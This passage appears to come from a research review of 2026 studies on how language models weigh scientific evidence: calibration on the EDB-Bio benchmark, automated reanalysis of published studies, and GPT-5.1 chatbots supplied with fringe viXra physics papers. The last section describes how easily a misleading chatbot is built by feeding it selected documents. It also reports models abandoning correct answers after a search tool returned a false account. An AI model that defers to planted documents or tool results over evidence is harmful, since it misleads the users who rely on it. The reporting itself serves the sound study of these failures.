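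They also trained Qwen3 models on tests that the same models had proposed when prompted to think in opposites. The trained models did better at a different game, in which they had to work out which objects switch on a machine. The 8-billion-parameter version also got better at correcting its wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. With up to five retries, it solved 60% of one set of problems, compared with 33% before training. The gains for the 32-billion-parameter version were small enough to be due to chance.

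### Weighing real biological results

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests models on published measurements, rather than invented evidence like that in the biology puzzle and the number game. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, covers the effects of drugs on genes in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits. A typical hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib increases the activity of a particular gene in one line of stomach cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 related results, such as the drug's effect on that gene in lung cancer cells, and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers score this probability against a measurement the model hasn't been shown.

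They express each change of mind as a Bayes factor, the ratio of the new odds to the old, on a logarithmic scale:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(new odds ÷ old odds).

Weight of evidence is measured in decibans, a unit that Alan Turing and I. J. Good introduced. If a result raises a model's credence from 0.5 to 0.8, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, and the result's weight for that model is 6 decibans.

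GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about three times out of four, but their probabilities were poor. Their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 or 0), were 0.288 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.277 for Claude Opus 5, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 0.5. Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident because they generally gave hypotheses probabilities that were too low.

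The test's design partly explains this. The researchers made half of the hypotheses true, but a biologist who expected most drugs to leave most genes unaffected would also start well below 50%. Telling the models to start with even odds improved their probabilities modestly but made their rankings worse. A simple correction of each model's probabilities, fitted to known outcomes in each field, lowered the Brier scores to 0.206 and 0.200. So the models' probabilities reflected useful information from the evidence but were poorly calibrated.

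Although their probabilities were too low overall, the models reacted too strongly to individual results. Igoe and colleagues compared the size of each update with the change in how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. If updates are the right size, the slope is 1. It was below 1 for every model, and only 0.13 for the small open model Qwen3-30B without reasoning. When that model multiplied its odds by 10, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only about 1.35. Random variation in the answers also lowers the slope, so the true overreaction is probably smaller than these slopes suggest.

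Imran and colleagues had found the opposite, that models update too little. But they judged each update against the model's own estimates of how likely the evidence was, not against how often the hypotheses proved true. A model that exaggerates the strength of evidence can update less than its own estimates imply and still update more than the outcomes justify.

The order of the evidence should not matter. To test whether it does, Igoe and colleagues moved one strong result to different positions in a list of ten. Putting it first instead of later raised the credence of Qwen3 without reasoning by 0.69 decibans, enough to turn 50% into 54%. The effects were small in the leading models, with a drop of 0.27 decibans for Claude Opus 5 and no clear difference for GPT-5.6 Sol.

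The researchers also paired a supporting result with an artificial result of equal size in the opposite direction. The weight a model gave to the pair should equal the sum of the weights it gave to each result alone. Qwen3 without reasoning missed this by 7.54 decibans, Claude Opus 5 by 1.55 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.26. This standard assumes that the results are independent, and a careful scientist might reasonably trust both less after seeing them conflict.

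Training reduced most of these errors. Igoe and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 for probabilities with low Brier scores, which lowered its score from 0.334 to 0.193. The slope rose to 0.89, close to the ideal, and the error on conflicting pairs fell to 0.94 decibans. A version that output only a number had a better Brier score, 0.177, but its slope was only 0.41 and its order effect, 1.01 decibans, was the largest of any model. A model can therefore give accurate final probabilities without weighing each result properly.

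When the researchers trained the numerical version on two of the fields and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed on roughly the right scale, but it ranked hypotheses only slightly better than the untrained model, or worse. Half of the hypotheses in each field were true, so it may have learned only to expect that proportion.

### Reanalysing published studies

A model that analyses raw data could in principle overturn a published result. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, one of its claims and the data for each of 180 studies, and had it write its own analysis. They ran the model five times on each study and averaged the effect sizes.

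Human researchers had reanalyzed 82 of the studies, so their estimates could be compared with the model's. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the published effects but only 0.11 with the human estimates. The model reached the published conclusion in 95% of these studies, compared with 83% for the human analysts.

This could mean that the model was reluctant to contradict a published result, but the two groups had different tasks. The researchers told the model to test the paper's claim, while the human analysts could choose their own defensible methods, and different methods can produce reasonable estimates that disagree. The correlation of 0.11 is also imprecise. With 82 studies, the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.3.

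Other results suggest that the model did not simply reproduce the paper. It recovered the published effect less often when given data from a later replication instead of the original data, as expected if its estimates depended on the data. Asking it to support the claim or to be sceptical made little difference. Giving it only the abstract also made little difference, but an abstract can still reveal the finding. A direct test would be to change the result stated in the paper but not the data. If the model's estimate followed the altered figure, the paper would be improperly influencing the analysis.

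### A chatbot supplied with fringe physics

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) examined the opposite failure in *Large language models eroding science understanding*. They built two chatbots from GPT-5.1 and gave each one ten papers from viXra, an online repository for alternative scientific views. One set concerned gravitational waves and the other the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure the constant precisely but have no accepted way to derive it from a deeper theory.

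The chatbot with the papers on the constant answered that it could be derived, for example from the golden ratio or from the best way to pack spheres. The chatbot with the papers on gravitational waves still said that detectors had recorded real signals, but it described them as oscillations of the vacuum rather than of spacetime. Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. On gravitational waves, ordinary GPT-5.1 scored between 6 and 10 on every question, and the altered version scored between 0 and 2. The results for the constant were similar.

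The papers on the fine-structure constant are weak evidence because, with enough mathematical constants to combine, someone can find a formula close to almost any number. A match is nearly as likely without a deeper law as with one. The formulas also conflict, which a reader could spot without knowing any physics. In one answer, the chatbot called them "independent but mutually consistent", yet it listed a paper that gives two different values for the constant. In another, it cited a model of electrons as knots that gives a value of about 1/136.85, instead of the measured 1/137.036.

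Collins and colleagues instructed the chatbots to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream research, so the experiment does not show whether the papers persuaded the model or it was just following instructions. To tell which, they would have needed to test a version with the papers but without that instruction. The experiment does show that a misleading chatbot is easy to build, since choosing the papers took about ten hours per subject and the model needed no retraining.

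Some evidence suggests that models go along with false information without being told to. Slocum and colleagues found that a model that had not been trained on false information often gave up correct answers after a search tool returned a detailed false account. Collins and colleagues asked several models to write up an invented discovery, a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models pointed this out. None mentioned that the detector could not have identified such a heavy black hole. The models were asked to write a paper, not to check the claim, so some might have caught the errors if asked directly.

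A better experiment would test for both failures at once. Researchers could give a model the fringe papers and, separately, a strong new measurement published after its training, without telling it to trust either. A model that weighed evidence well would change its answer only for the measurement. One that changed its answer for both would be deferring to documents, and one that changed it for neither would be keeping what it learned in training despite strong evidence.
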